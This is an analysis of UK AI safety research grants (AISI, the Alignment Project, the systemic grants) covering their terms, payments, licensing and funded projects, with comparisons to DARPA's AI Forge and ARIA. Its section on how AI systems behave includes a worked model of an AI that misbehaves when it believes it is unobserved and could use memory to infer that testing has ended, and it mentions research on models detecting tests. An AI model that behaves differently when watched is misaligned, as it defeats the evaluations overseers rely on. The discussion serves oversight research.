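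AISI doesn't pay for contingencies, training or the cost of setting up a new organisation. Excluding contingencies makes sense, because a contingency budget is easy to spend whether or not anything goes wrong. But it leaves overseas hosts exposed to changes in exchange rates, because AISI sets grants in sterling. If the pound fell by 5%, a host with a £400,000 grant would lose £20,000 of spending power and have no reserve to cover it.

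The grant doesn't cover training, which is harder to reconcile with AISI's wish to attract newcomers. AISI expects teams to already have the skills they need, so an economist couldn't use the grant to pay for a course on how developers train language models. The Research Sponsor's free advice may partly make up for this.

Hosts can accept money from other funders for the same project, but must declare it first, and DSIT can refuse to allow it. This helps DSIT avoid paying for work that somebody else has already funded.

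### Lobbying and public criticism

Grantees can't spend the money on lobbying, which DSIT defines as trying to influence Parliament, government, political activity, legislation or regulation. The ban covers lobbying by outside firms and by the grantee's own staff. Without it, the state could end up paying for campaigns to influence its own decisions.

The exceptions are fairly generous. Grantees can use the grant to pay for giving evidence to parliamentary committees, answering relevant public consultations and offering evidence-based advice in line with the grant's objectives. A charity could therefore use the grant to tell a Commons committee what its tests had found, but not to use those findings to persuade MPs to vote for a bill. It could still pay for that campaign with other donations if it kept the two sets of costs apart. Separating the costs is mainly a burden for policy groups,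 whose staff may both advise and campaign in the same week.

A less conspicuous term could affect what grantees say in public. DSIT can suspend, reduce or reclaim a grant if any director or employee of the host "brings the Authority into disrepute" during the project. At a university, that covers thousands of people who have nothing to do with the research. DSIT seems unlikely to punish a university for a paper criticising AISI, but the agreement contains no exception for honest criticism, though one could be added in a sentence.

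### Payment in arrears

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays in arrears, after grantees have spent their own money. Under the Challenge Fund's first terms, it normally paid only once, at the end of the project, after approving a final report, though it would consider part payments during some projects. In June 2025, after feedback from applicants, AISI switched to monthly payments, among other changes, to ease the strain on cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's listing service, gives the fund's closing date as 1 August 2025, so a charity put off by the old terms had about two months to apply.

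The Alignment Project also pays monthly in arrears. The host must first pay its bills, then claim the money by the tenth working day of the following month. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim, but sets itself no deadline for approval.

A small charity might have a £180,000 project that costs £30,000 a month for six months. If it claims two weeks after the end of each month, and DSIT approves the claim two weeks later and pays after another 30 days, each payment arrives about two months after the end of the month it covers. The table compares this schedule with a single final payment, on the assumption that it would also take two months. The figures are the amounts of its own money the charity has tied up just before any payment arrives.

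| End of month | Total spent | Advanced by the charity if paid once | Advanced by the charity if paid monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| 2 | £60,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| 3 | £90,000 | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| 4 | £120,000 | £120,000 | £90,000 |
| 5 | £150,000 | £150,000 | £90,000 |
| 6 | £180,000 | £180,000 | £90,000 |
| 7 | £180,000 | £180,000 | £60,000 |
| 8 | £180,000 | £180,000 | £30,000 |

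Monthly payment reduces the most the charity must advance from £180,000 to £90,000. If the charity spends £500,000 a year and keeps three months' spending in reserve, it has £125,000, which is enough under the monthly system but not if the grant is paid in full at the end. Innovate UK's *Project Setup for Successful Applicants* (2023) describes a third arrangement, quarterly payment in arrears. With the same two-month delay, the charity would have to advance £150,000.

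The result depends heavily on how quickly DSIT approves claims. If approval took six weeks instead of two, each payment would arrive about three months after the month it covered, and the charity would need £120,000. A published approval deadline would therefore help small organisations a good deal and cost DSIT very little.

The charity could borrow the money. At 8%, it would pay about £6,000 in interest under the original system and £3,000 under the monthly one. But it would need DSIT's written consent to borrow in connection with the grant, and AISI's guidance doesn't list loan interest as an eligible cost.

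In exceptional circumstances, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) may make one payment in advance. If a £30,000 advance replaced the first claim, the charity would still have to find £90,000, but a month later. If AISI instead deducted the advance from the final claim, the most the charity would have to find would fall to £60,000.

The government has good reason to pay in arrears, because it sees evidence of the work before it pays and doesn't have to recover money from a bankrupt charity or a company on another continent. But the grantee risks spending money and not being reimbursed. Under the Challenge Fund's original terms, a charity could have spent £180,000 before learning that AISI wouldn't approve its report.

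### Reports, changes and cancellation

DSIT's standard agreement requires monthly performance reports, but grantees in the systemic programme had to submit them quarterly. They also had to tell their project officer immediately if their spending differed from the plan by more than 5% of the annual budget.

Under DSIT's agreement, the host can't change the funded activities unless the two sides agree in writing, but DSIT can change them, or the size of the grant, with reasonable written notice. The restriction on the host is awkward for research, since the results of a first experiment often show that the second is pointless. A grantee with a helpful Sponsor may rarely have a problem.

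DSIT can also demand repayment of some or all of the grant if it considers progress unsatisfactory. It must first give the host a chance to fix the problem if it thinks that is possible. It judges progress mainly against measures agreed at the start, so their wording matters. For example, a negative result can meet a target to "test whether the method works" but may not meet a target to "show that the method works".

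Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice. DSIT shortened this from the three months in its general terms. Thirty working days is about six weeks, a quarter of a six-month project. DSIT accepts no liability for the cost of ending staff contracts, so a university that had hired someone for the project would have to cover it.

The host must also provide independent assurance that it spent the grant properly. DSIT and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, can inspect the host's records for seven years after the agreement ends. Universities keep such records anyway, but a small charity has to maintain them for seven years after a project that may have lasted only six months.

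AISI says the terms are typically not negotiable. A forum post, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, quotes a firmer statement that grants funded by DSIT and AISI are "not subject to negotiation". Fixed terms let AISI treat applicants equally and avoid paying lawyers to negotiate dozens of agreements.

AISI may not have had much freedom to rewrite the grant terms. DSIT used the same layout for a pilot fund for AI training, and the *IBF Call 3 Grant Funding Agreement Template*, from another government scheme, has many of the same headings. But fixed terms can exclude good applicants. For example, the host must accept English law and cover any losses the project causes DSIT, and some foreign public universities may not have the legal power to agree to that.

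The published agreement also needs proofreading. More than a dozen of its cross-references point to a "paragraph 0", which doesn't exist, and several of them concern when DSIT can reclaim the money. Hosts should be able to tell which terms apply, especially since they can't negotiate them.

### Who owns the results and who can publish them

The grantee owns what it produces. In return, DSIT receives a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the results to support other projects. DSIT can also let others use the results and can sell products that contain them. The licence is non-exclusive, so the grantee can still use or sell its own work.

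The public-interest argument for the licence is strong, because taxpayers shouldn't have to pay twice for the same software. The licence makes little difference to a mathematician who wants everyone to read their proof, but it matters much more to a group that hopes to sell a tool for monitoring AI systems, because DSIT could pass the tool to a competitor working on another government project.

The licence may also be broader than DSIT intended. It covers all material that the host produces during the funding period, which at a university could include every department's work. DSIT separately lets each side keep ownership of unrelated work, so it probably wants a licence only for the project's results. A university's lawyers would still want that limit in writing.

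The terms of the systemic grants did more than DSIT's licence to make research available to the public. The AI Safety Institute required grantees to make every reasonable effort to publicise their findings, and to release any software under an open-source licence unless UKRI agreed otherwise. DSIT's licence gives the government access to the results but doesn't oblige anyone to publish the code.

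When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and told them to check before releasing results. An academic with a DSIT grant seems to be free to publish by default. DSIT treats publication as an eligible cost and asks for an acknowledgement. Its agreement has no general requirement for approval, although grantees must keep DSIT's confidential information secret.

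Deciding case by case is sensible for research on attacks, since nobody can know in advance whether a project will find a dangerous way around a model's safeguards. But it leaves academics unsure what they will be allowed to publish. Before signing, a grantee doing such work would be wise to settle who decides whether a result is too dangerous to publish and how long the decision can take. A limit of 60 days, for example, would give a company time to fix a flaw without letting it delay a paper indefinitely. Projects backed by venture capital may face further restrictions to protect commercial secrets.

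### Companies, subsidies and equity

A government grant can give one company an unfair advantage over its competitors, so British law limits subsidies to enterprises. It makes some allowance for small subsidies, known as Minimal Financial Assistance. According to AISI, an enterprise may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 of this assistance over the last three fiscal years.

AISI's wording refers to money a company has already received, but a new grant presumably counts too, since the limit would otherwise have little effect. On that reading, a company that had already received £200,000 could accept only another £115,000. The average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 would exceed the limit on its own.

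An enterprise in this sense is an organisation that offers goods or services on a market. AISI says that the limit generally doesn't apply to universities and non-profits, but that a research body that sells AI models, for example, might be an enterprise. A charity that sells safety audits should therefore check whether it counts as one before applying. A university doing basic research could receive £1 million without being subject to the limit.

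DSIT's agreement also requires the funded work to be non-commercial, so a company couldn't use one of these grants to develop a product, even if the grant was well below £315,000.

Companies that apply to the Alignment Project may instead get venture capital in exchange for equity (a share of the company). AISI doesn't explain why it treats companies differently, but two reasons seem likely. The subsidy rules matter less when private investors buy shares on ordinary terms, because they aren't giving the company public money. Investors will also want part of the profit if a company turns the research into a profitable product, and a university usually has no shares to offer them.

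A grantee gives up no ownership but has to account for every pound of the grant. Suppose, by contrast, that an investor pays £500,000 for 10% of a company. If the company later sells for £20 million without having issued more shares, the investor gets £2 million. If it fails, the investor normally loses the £500,000 and the founders don't have to repay it.

The forum post gives a range of $100,000 to $2 million for start-ups. The investors probably include some of the coalition's private members, such as Sympatico Ventures. Equity suits a company with a product that AI developers might buy, but it is a poor fit for safety research with no obvious customer. A company doing that research may be better off finding a university partner.

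### Why some projects last only six months

AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last 4 to 6 months, and that projects in the wider Alignment Project last 6 to 24 months. It didn't give a reason, but the government's financial year, which runs from April to March, probably partly explains these lengths. Departments receive their budgets by financial year and can't freely carry unspent money into the next one. DSIT can also raise or lower a grant for the following financial year, and can reclaim any advance funding the grantee hasn't spent by the end of March. Philanthropic funders don't have to follow this calendar, so they can promise two years of support more easily.

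The planned timetable only roughly fits this explanation. After the decisions planned for November 2025, a host had two weeks to sign the agreement and about two more to start work. A project that used all that time would have begun between 3 and 17 December. Even a four-month project would then have finished in April, and a six-month project in June. AISI may also have wanted quick results, or a cheap way to find out which teams deserved more money.

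University hiring makes the schedule harder to meet. Suppose a professor wins a grant on 19 November and needs four months to advertise a post, interview candidates and wait for the chosen candidate to leave another job. The new researcher arrives in the second half of March, when a four-month project that started in December would be nearly over.

Applicants to AISI could include recruitment time in their plans or ask to start in the next financial year, and AISI promised not to reject a strong proposal just because the team still had to hire someone. But DSIT can treat a grant as in default if work hasn't begun within three months of the official start date, so a team that is still hiring should make sure the agreement sets that date late enough. Grantees in the systemic programme had less room for delay, because it allowed extensions only in exceptional circumstances linked to equality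 law.

Even with a later start, few good researchers will leave a secure job, or move to another country, for a six-month contract. A grant can pay a PhD student to work on the project, but it isn't meant to fund a four-year doctorate. Short grants therefore mostly pay people the host already employs. This favours large research groups with staff to spare, and it makes additionality harder to judge, because the university might have paid the same people to do similar work anyway.

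## Which universities, companies and civil society groups are funded

Universities have won most of the grants AISI has announced, as one would expect from the terms of its agreements. Companies and specialist safety groups lead a few projects. Trade unions and campaigning charities lead none of the 20 systemic projects, although several of them concern the people these groups represent.

### The 20 systemic projects

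AISI lists the leaders, organisations and title of every Systemic AI Safety project. If the first organisation listed for each project is the lead, 13 universities lead 17 of the 20 projects. Oxford leads three, Edinburgh and King's College London two each, and ten others one each. The other three leads are the Alan Turing Institute; the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator; and Newton's Tree, a company that helps hospitals run AI tools.

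All 20 leads are in the UK, as the rules required: 16 in England, three in Scotland, one in Northern Ireland and none in Wales. Two projects have partners abroad. McGill University and the research institute Mila in Canada are working with Oxford on AI agents that check information, and Queensland University of Technology in Australia is working with Southampton on privacy.

The projects' subjects vary more than the organisations do. AISI describes seven themes but doesn't assign projects to them, so the table groups the projects by subject, based on their titles. A few could fit in another group, especially the University of East Anglia's project on "resilience and accountability", which is counted here under high-stakes uses.

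| Theme | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes uses, such as medicine, law and transport | 7 | AI agents in judicial decisions (Ulster); artificial data for developing self-driving vehicles (Coventry) |
| Workers and public services | 3 | Skills for people who work with automated machines (King's College London) |
| Security of AI infrastructure | 3 | AI agents that operate computers (Oxford); confidential use of AI models (Imperial College London) |
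| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | False content during security incidents (Alan Turing Institute) |
| Privacy | 2 | Models that work out where someone took a photograph (Southampton) |
| Interaction between AI agents | 2 | Competition and cooperation in games (Edinburgh) |
| How AI systems make decisions | 1 | Choices with no best option (Oxford) |

AISI describes these as seed grants of up to £200,000 each for about 12 months of work. The 20 projects therefore cost at most £4 million, less than half the £8.5 million maximum announced for the programme. The plan to extend the most promising projects may account for some of the difference.

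### The Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund

Researchers in 42 countries applied to the Alignment Project, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports that the first 60 awards went to projects in eight countries. The table covers ten of these projects. The UK AI Security Institute described three when it announced the winners, and Brooks described the four that CIFAR supports. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from the university's management science and engineering department, describes two more, and the ELLIS Institute (2026), an AI research centre in Tübingen, describes one.

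| Lead researchers or organisation | Country | Main field | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Canada | AI | Can a system make predictions without pursuing goals of its own? |
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) | United States | Economics | Which rules and incentives keep AI under control? |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | United States | Physics | Can developers predict what training will produce? |
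| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | United States | Engineering | How could training produce a catastrophically misaligned system? |
| John Duchi (Stanford) | United States | Statistics | What data do AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences? |
| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Canada | AI | Can game theory guarantee safe behaviour when AI agents work together? |
| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Canada | Statistics | Can further training reliably correct a system already in use? |
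| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Canada | Physics | Do models learn the process that generated their data? |
| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | Canada | Statistics | How often do very rare failures happen? |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute) | Germany | AI | Can a model tell when someone is testing it? |

Universities lead eight of these ten projects, a non-profit leads one and a research institute leads the other. The ten don't reliably show where all 60 projects are based. CIFAR publicised every award it made, so Canada is probably overrepresented, and the table includes no British project even though a British institute runs the fund. Awards do appear somewhat concentrated, since Stanford researchers lead at least three of the 60 projects.

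The Tübingen grant is also much longer than the four to six months AISI usually advised for projects it funds directly. The ELLIS Institute says that DSIT is paying five researchers to work full time for two years. If the grant stayed within the normal maximum of £1 million, it provides at most £100,000 per researcher per year, including any overheads and computing. DSIT can evidently commit money for two years, so the short projects seem to reflect a preference as much as a budget rule.

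The UK AI Security Institute doesn't seem to have published the Challenge Fund's awards. Its grants page, in a version from before the fund closed, gives the rules but names no recipients, and no later list has appeared alongside those for the other two programmes. The fund accepted only academic institutions and non-profits, so it can't have paid companies directly, but how it divided the money between universities and non-profits is unknown.

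### Projects on how AI systems behave

LawZero wants to build an AI system that predicts events but has no goal of influencing them. Its proposed design, *Scientist AI*, would estimate the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true, given the evidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes training that aims only to make these estimates consistent with each other. For example, it would be inconsistent to give a 70% chance that a bridge will need repairs this year and a 40% chance that it won't.

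The training also has to exclude the effects of the system's own predictions. If a widely trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system that is rewarded after its release for correct forecasts could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. LawZero's design avoids that incentive by never training the system on the results of predictions it has already given people.

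Under the Alignment Project, LawZero is working on a way to track where web data came from and how trustworthy it is, so that the model can separate facts from opinions. It also wants the system's proposer and checker to communicate in ordinary language that people can read. A commercial limitation is that many companies want AI that carries out tasks, while a system that only predicts would need a person or another system to act on its answers.

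Bergemann and Morris use tools from economics to study control. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules so that participants who pursue their own interests still produce the result the designer wants. Information design is the study of what each participant should know. The project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time. It also examines what a system should remember, a choice economists don't have when they design rules for people.

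A simplified example shows why forgetting might help. An AI system gains 10 points if it misbehaves unobserved and loses 40 if it misbehaves during a test. If it thinks the chance of being in a test is *q*, misbehaving raises its expected score only when 10(1 − *q*) is greater than 40*q*, or when *q* is below 20%. A developer who makes a quarter of the tasks tests would therefore deter it. But a system that remembers its earlier tasks might work out that testing had ended, and *q* would fall to zero. Erasing its memory between tasks could keep *q* at 25%.

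The ELLIS Institute's project is relevant to whether this would work in practice. If an AI system can recognise a test from how it is written, erasing the system's memory won't keep it unsure whether it is being tested. The economists' model would then need an extra term for how well the system can tell tests from real tasks, which experiments like the ones in Tübingen could measure.

Silverstein and Ganguli's project draws on physics. Energy Conserving Descent, the optimiser that Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, treats training like a ball rolling over hills without friction. The ball can't come to rest in the first valley it finds, and physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each region. The Stanford team also plans to change a language model's attention blocks, which relate each word to the others, to see whether training gets faster. It hopes to steer training away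 from simple solutions that are misaligned. AISI wants this kind of research because a model can do well on its training measure and still act unsafely in a new setting.

Jiang, a statistician and fellow at the Alberta institute Amii, will use tools from other fields that deal with rare events, which AI researchers have so far used little, according to Amii (2026). Ruling out rare failures by ordinary testing takes many trials. If a tester tries a model 3,000 times and sees no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000. For a model that handles a million requests a day, this still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million by the same method would take about three million trials without a failure.

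### Projects on where people use AI

Some of the systemic awards fund work on problems that training a model better would not solve. At Queen Mary University of London, Gina Neff leads Work for AI Safety, a project on the skills and working arrangements that people need to counter AI risks in the workplace. AISI's summary of the programme mentions AI risk training for union workers, which fits this project better than any other on the list. Such training could help an employee notice, for instance, that scheduling software leaves too little rest between shifts, a fault that a laboratory test of the software wouldn't reveal.

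HSE leads a project called SAFEHAZ with Emlyn Square, on the safe use of AI in high-hazard environments such as chemical plants. These workplaces already have detailed safety procedures, and the difficult part is deciding how those procedures should deal with software whose behaviour is hard to predict. Because HSE is the regulator, it could put useful findings into its own guidance without persuading another organisation. But it also has its own scientists and a duty to understand new hazards, so it might have done some of this work without a grant.

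The Newton's Tree project, led by Haris Shuaib, is about how hospitals can introduce large language models and oversee their use. A hospital might use a model to summarise a patient's notes, for example, and someone would have to check the summaries, including after the supplier updates the model. A company that already works with hospitals can probably study this more realistically than a university department could. It also has a commercial interest in the answer, since a finding that hospitals need more monitoring could help it sell monitoring software.

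Nick Hawes leads Oxford's project on hard choices with the philosopher Ruth Chang. Hawes directs the Oxford Robotics Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. The project's title refers to "parity", Chang's term for options that are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. For example, someone may find neither a career in music nor one in law better, and still find neither better if the law salary rises slightly. If the careers had been equal, the raise would have made law better. An AI system that gives every option a score can't represent parity, because one score is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. A system that could recognise parity might pass such choices to a person instead of choosing arbitrarily.

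### What each group contributes

Universities bring methods, trained researchers and the habit of publishing. They can also put people from different departments on one project, as Oxford did with a roboticist and a philosopher. Academics lead most of the projects. They also have the most say in the advice on which questions matter, since five of the seven expert advisers to the Alignment Project listed on the AISI website have university posts.

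Companies that use AI can supply data on how it fails and know how staff work with it. Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics are partners in King's College London's project on workforce skills, where their experience with automated machines is presumably useful. But Newton's Tree is the only company that leads a systemic project. Big AI companies are involved mainly as funders of the Alignment Project, and Google DeepMind is involved through one adviser, Sydney Levine. Little of the money in AISI's published awards therefore seems to reach companies as grants, although some start-ups may have received investment from the coalition's private members.

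Specialist safety groups know the literature and can start work quickly. LawZero is the only one to receive any of the ten Alignment Project awards in the table, and none of these groups leads a systemic project. Redwood Research's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is an adviser. These groups also have other funders. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, for example, supports Apollo Research, as well as universities such as the California Institute of Technology, which is developing a way to detect biological threats that mimic known proteins.

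AISI's list of systemic awards includes no union, patient group or charity as a lead or partner, and none is among the Alignment Project's advisers. They may still be involved informally, because the list shows only the project leads and their organisations. These groups hear about harms from the people who suffer them. They can alert researchers to a problem before anyone has collected data on it, and they may notice when a proposed solution would be unworkable.

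The absence of civil society groups hardly matters for research on complexity theory, but it is a weakness in a programme about society's resilience, because people who attend a training course usually have less influence on a project than people who helped to choose its question. AISI hasn't published how many civil society groups applied, so it is unclear whether they were rejected or didn't apply. Terms that are hard for small organisations to meet may have discouraged some. AISI could test this by paying a union or patient group for perhaps ten days of work on each relevant project. At £400 a day, that would cost £4,000, or 2% of a £200,000 grant.

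### Whether money brings in new researchers

The UK AI Security Institute wanted the Alignment Project to attract people who, in the words of its call, "may have never considered this topic before". CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement demande de propositions* (2025), the French version of its call, lists 11 research areas. About half, including cryptography, game theory and cognitive science, have long histories outside AI. The winners partly reflect this range. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the portfolio covers economics, cryptography and computational complexity, among other fields.

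Researchers don't change subject easily, however. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used US National Institutes of Health data to study how scientists responded to grants reserved for particular topics. He found that it took a substantial amount of money to move a scientist even slightly away from their usual work. But he also found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, which might more than make up for the extra cost.

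His estimates come from biomedical research, so the amounts don't apply to alignment. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and staff with different skills, while an economist mostly needs time to read. But economics is further from AI than research on one disease is from research on another. The more useful lesson is probably that it costs less to move researchers to a nearby topic than to a distant one.

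The researchers in the known awards seem to be staying close to their earlier work, applying familiar methods to a new problem. Silverstein helped develop her optimiser before she applied it to alignment, and Bergemann and Morris are bringing theories they have used for years. Kahn will use simulated data from high-energy physics, where researchers know the process that generated the data and can check whether a model has learned it. Some of the apparent newcomers also had existing ties to AI. Jiang and Kong are statisticians, but both hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so they are at most new to alignment, not to AI.

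This is a sensible way to use a short grant, because the researcher can produce something within a year or two, but it also makes it easy to return to their old subject when the money runs out. The 800 applications are therefore weak evidence that the fund has changed what people work on. Applying takes a few days, and some applicants may have described research they already planned in terms that suited the call.

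If half of the 60 awards went to newcomers, at the average of £450,000, the fund spent £13.5 million on them. If one in five of those newcomers kept working on alignment afterwards, the fund gained six lasting recruits at £2.25 million each. If half did, it gained 15 at £900,000 each. This rough calculation overstates the cost of recruitment because it leaves out the value of the research itself. But the cost per recruit depends so much on how many stay that AISI should probably follow up its grantees a few years later if recruitment was one of its aims.

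### Newcomers or specialists

The simplest reason to fund specialists is that they waste less time. They know which ideas have failed, already have working code, and need less help from a Research Sponsor. The ELLIS Institute's work on whether models can detect that they are being tested would be hard for a newcomer, because it requires a good knowledge of current models and how people test them.

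Specialists are also easier for a funder to assess. The *FAR.AI Grant Program*, run by a non-profit safety research group with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. FAR.AI said it did this because it had limited capacity to evaluate proposals, and that it planned to open public calls later. Nomination saves work, but it favours people whom the experts already know. AISI has enough staff to read 800 applications, so it can look for people whom a small charity would miss.

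Governments have a stronger case than philanthropists for funding newcomers. Transformer, which Open Philanthropy also funds, estimated that the foundation spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project has £27 million, or about $34 million by BusinessToday's conversion. That is nearly three times as much, though it covers grants that last up to two years. The established groups may not have enough good researchers to use all that money well, and giving them more could replace what philanthropists would have paid.

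Some research already receives money from more than one of these funders. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. This doesn't show that either grant was unnecessary, since shared funding can make a larger project possible. But a public funder can more easily claim to have added something when it pays an economist or a physicist who had no other source of money for alignment research.

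Newcomers also bring different assumptions, which is useful in a small field whose members read each other's papers and compete for the same grants. But specialists will already know some of their ideas. This matters least for self-contained mathematical problems, where a correct proof is useful whoever wrote it, and most for experiments on the latest models. AISI could reasonably reserve much of its theory money for people from other fields and expect more experience from those who run experiments. It could also pay a specialist to join a newcomer's project one day a week, which would give the newcomer more regular help than a monthly call with a Sponsor.

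## Other ways governments fund outside safety research

Other public bodies fund outside research differently from AISI, which gives grants. In the United States, AI companies helped choose the questions for a new research programme. At ARIA, a programme director can move millions of pounds to different work midway through a programme. Canada funds researchers' own ideas separately from the government's projects. The European Commission buys safety tests under contract, and DARPA has offered prizes for software that fixes security flaws.

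### AI Forge

AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and NSF with US CAISI as a close partner, pays American universities for AI research useful to national security. It covers interpretability (making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people), AI control (making systems reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping them working properly under deliberate attack). In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had asked DARPA to lead research in all three areas.

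DARPA chose the research questions before it invited any university to apply. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for the programme's research teams, lists the 15 challenges that came out of the workshop, five in each of three areas. One is to find a way to check an AI system's scientific results when its knowledge exceeds that of the experts checking them. Another is to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without looking inside the model. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

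DARPA justifies spending public money on these problems by saying that companies neglect them because they offer no immediate commercial payoff. The same companies helped write the list. Their involvement is useful because they know where today's methods fail and would have to adopt many of the solutions, but they are unlikely to suggest research they would rather nobody did. AI companies also have their own interpretability and security teams, so some of the challenges may describe work they would have paid for anyway.

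DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information dated 1 June, gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. Each could send one response of up to eight pages, approved by a senior administrator. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and treats them as proof of urgent national demand, but they are weaker evidence than that because responding committed a university to nothing and put it on DARPA's list of interested institutions.

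DARPA calls the funded projects Project Ventures. They last up to a year, and in June DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million per project, including overheads, according to *About AI Forge*, the public site run by GovSignals, which operates the application system. Computing is extra, since applicants estimate the cloud or model credits they need but leave the cost out of their main budget. The cap is more than twice the Alignment Project's average grant, and DARPA also promises access to advanced models, which AISI doesn't do in its published terms.

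Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the forum. It passes the universities' proposals to a Governing Council, which invites some teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. At the end of the project, the team demonstrates its results to the Council.

This Council's membership is unclear. GovSignals lists the government sponsors but not the Council's members, and NSF describes a forum in which universities, industry and government will fund, guide and manage the projects together. If companies have votes, they will help choose the winners as well as the questions. NSF's 2023 programme with Open Philanthropy gave donors no such vote. DARPA warned universities that company representatives who joined the forum could read their June responses.

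A university can submit only one proposal per round. If ten research groups at one university want to apply, the university has to reject nine of them before DARPA sees anything. This saves the Council a lot of reading, but it leaves much of the selection to university administrators, who may favour a well-known professor over a newcomer with an odd idea. The rule helps small institutions, since the University of Central Arkansas gets as many entries as MIT. A researcher whose own university has chosen someone else can still join another university's team.

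The programme is much less open to foreigners than AISI's. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, even as technical leads, but each needs government approval before the pitch. American computer science departments employ many researchers from abroad, so the rule probably excludes some strong candidates, particularly younger ones who don't yet have permanent residence.

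DARPA wants grantees to release their results under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use and modify the code. It told universities unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond. This goes further than AISI's licence, which doesn't require publication. A university gives up some chance of selling its work, but outside researchers can check it and agencies can use it without negotiating a price.

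The deadline for AI Forge's first call was 24 August 2026, according to Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a commercial list of grants. The programme's site showed no active projects two days later, and DARPA's own page still listed no awards in late October. Two months is a normal time to hear pitches and negotiate subcontracts, so the lack of awards is not yet a sign of trouble. DARPA expects a new call about every six months, and universities that fail in one round can revise their ideas for the next. Once the projects start, teams will struggle, as AISI's grantees do, to hire good people for a year or less.

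### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA gives a programme director a budget and considerable freedom in how to spend it. The director publishes a thesis on what the programme is trying to achieve and why it might work, and funds projects that fit the thesis. The web page for ARIA's main AI safety programme, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million, about twice the Alignment Project's total. The work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027.

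David Dalrymple, the first director, based the programme on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Unlike a test, which checks a sample of cases, a proof covers every case the specification describes. The method's weakness is that the specification may be wrong. Software proven never to overload a power line, for example, could still overload it if the proof relied on an inaccurate mathematical model of the line.

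In the original plan, a powerful AI system would stay in a secure facility and produce narrower tools for tasks such as balancing an energy grid. Each tool would need a mathematical guarantee of safety before anyone used it. Dalrymple hoped that a working example would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" of this kind. He divided the work into three technical areas.

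| Original part | Purpose | What ARIA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Build the language and software for writing specifications and checking proofs | Renamed it Tooling and gave it £18 million more |
| Machine learning | Develop AI that can use those tools | Cancelled it in late 2025 |
| Applications | Try the approach in areas such as energy, telecommunications and clinical trials | Moved the focus to cybersecurity in 2026 |

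ARIA had planned to spend £18 million, nearly a third of the whole budget, on one new organisation for the machine-learning work. ARIA (2025) first set aside £1 million for up to five teams to develop full proposals, but anyone could enter the final competition. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required applicants to write 30 to 50 pages on their research, governance and security, and to secure conditional pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders. The host had to be a British non-profit. Companies and universities couldn't receive the money directly, but they could set up a separate non-profit to receive it.

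ARIA abandoned the competition close to its deadline of 1 October 2025. Dalrymple describes the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He concluded that commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop. He told colleagues he would probably choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and after a call the chief executive agreed to stop.

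The argument for this decision is strong. A more cautious funder might have read every proposal and then awarded the £18 million because it was budgeted, even though the work was losing its value. ARIA spent at most £1 million, less than 6% of the planned award, to keep the option open. Ammann cites some later evidence that general-purpose models were improving quickly in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Writing software is not the same as proving it correct, but the skills overlap.

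Applicants fared worse. If five teams split the preparatory money equally, each received £200,000, but anyone else preparing a bid did so at their own expense. Some may also have spent months persuading donors to pledge money for an organisation that will never exist. ARIA could reduce this unfairness by paying a fixed sum to every serious applicant when it cancels a call late. Paying 20 teams £10,000 each would have cost £200,000, about 1% of the money it redirected.

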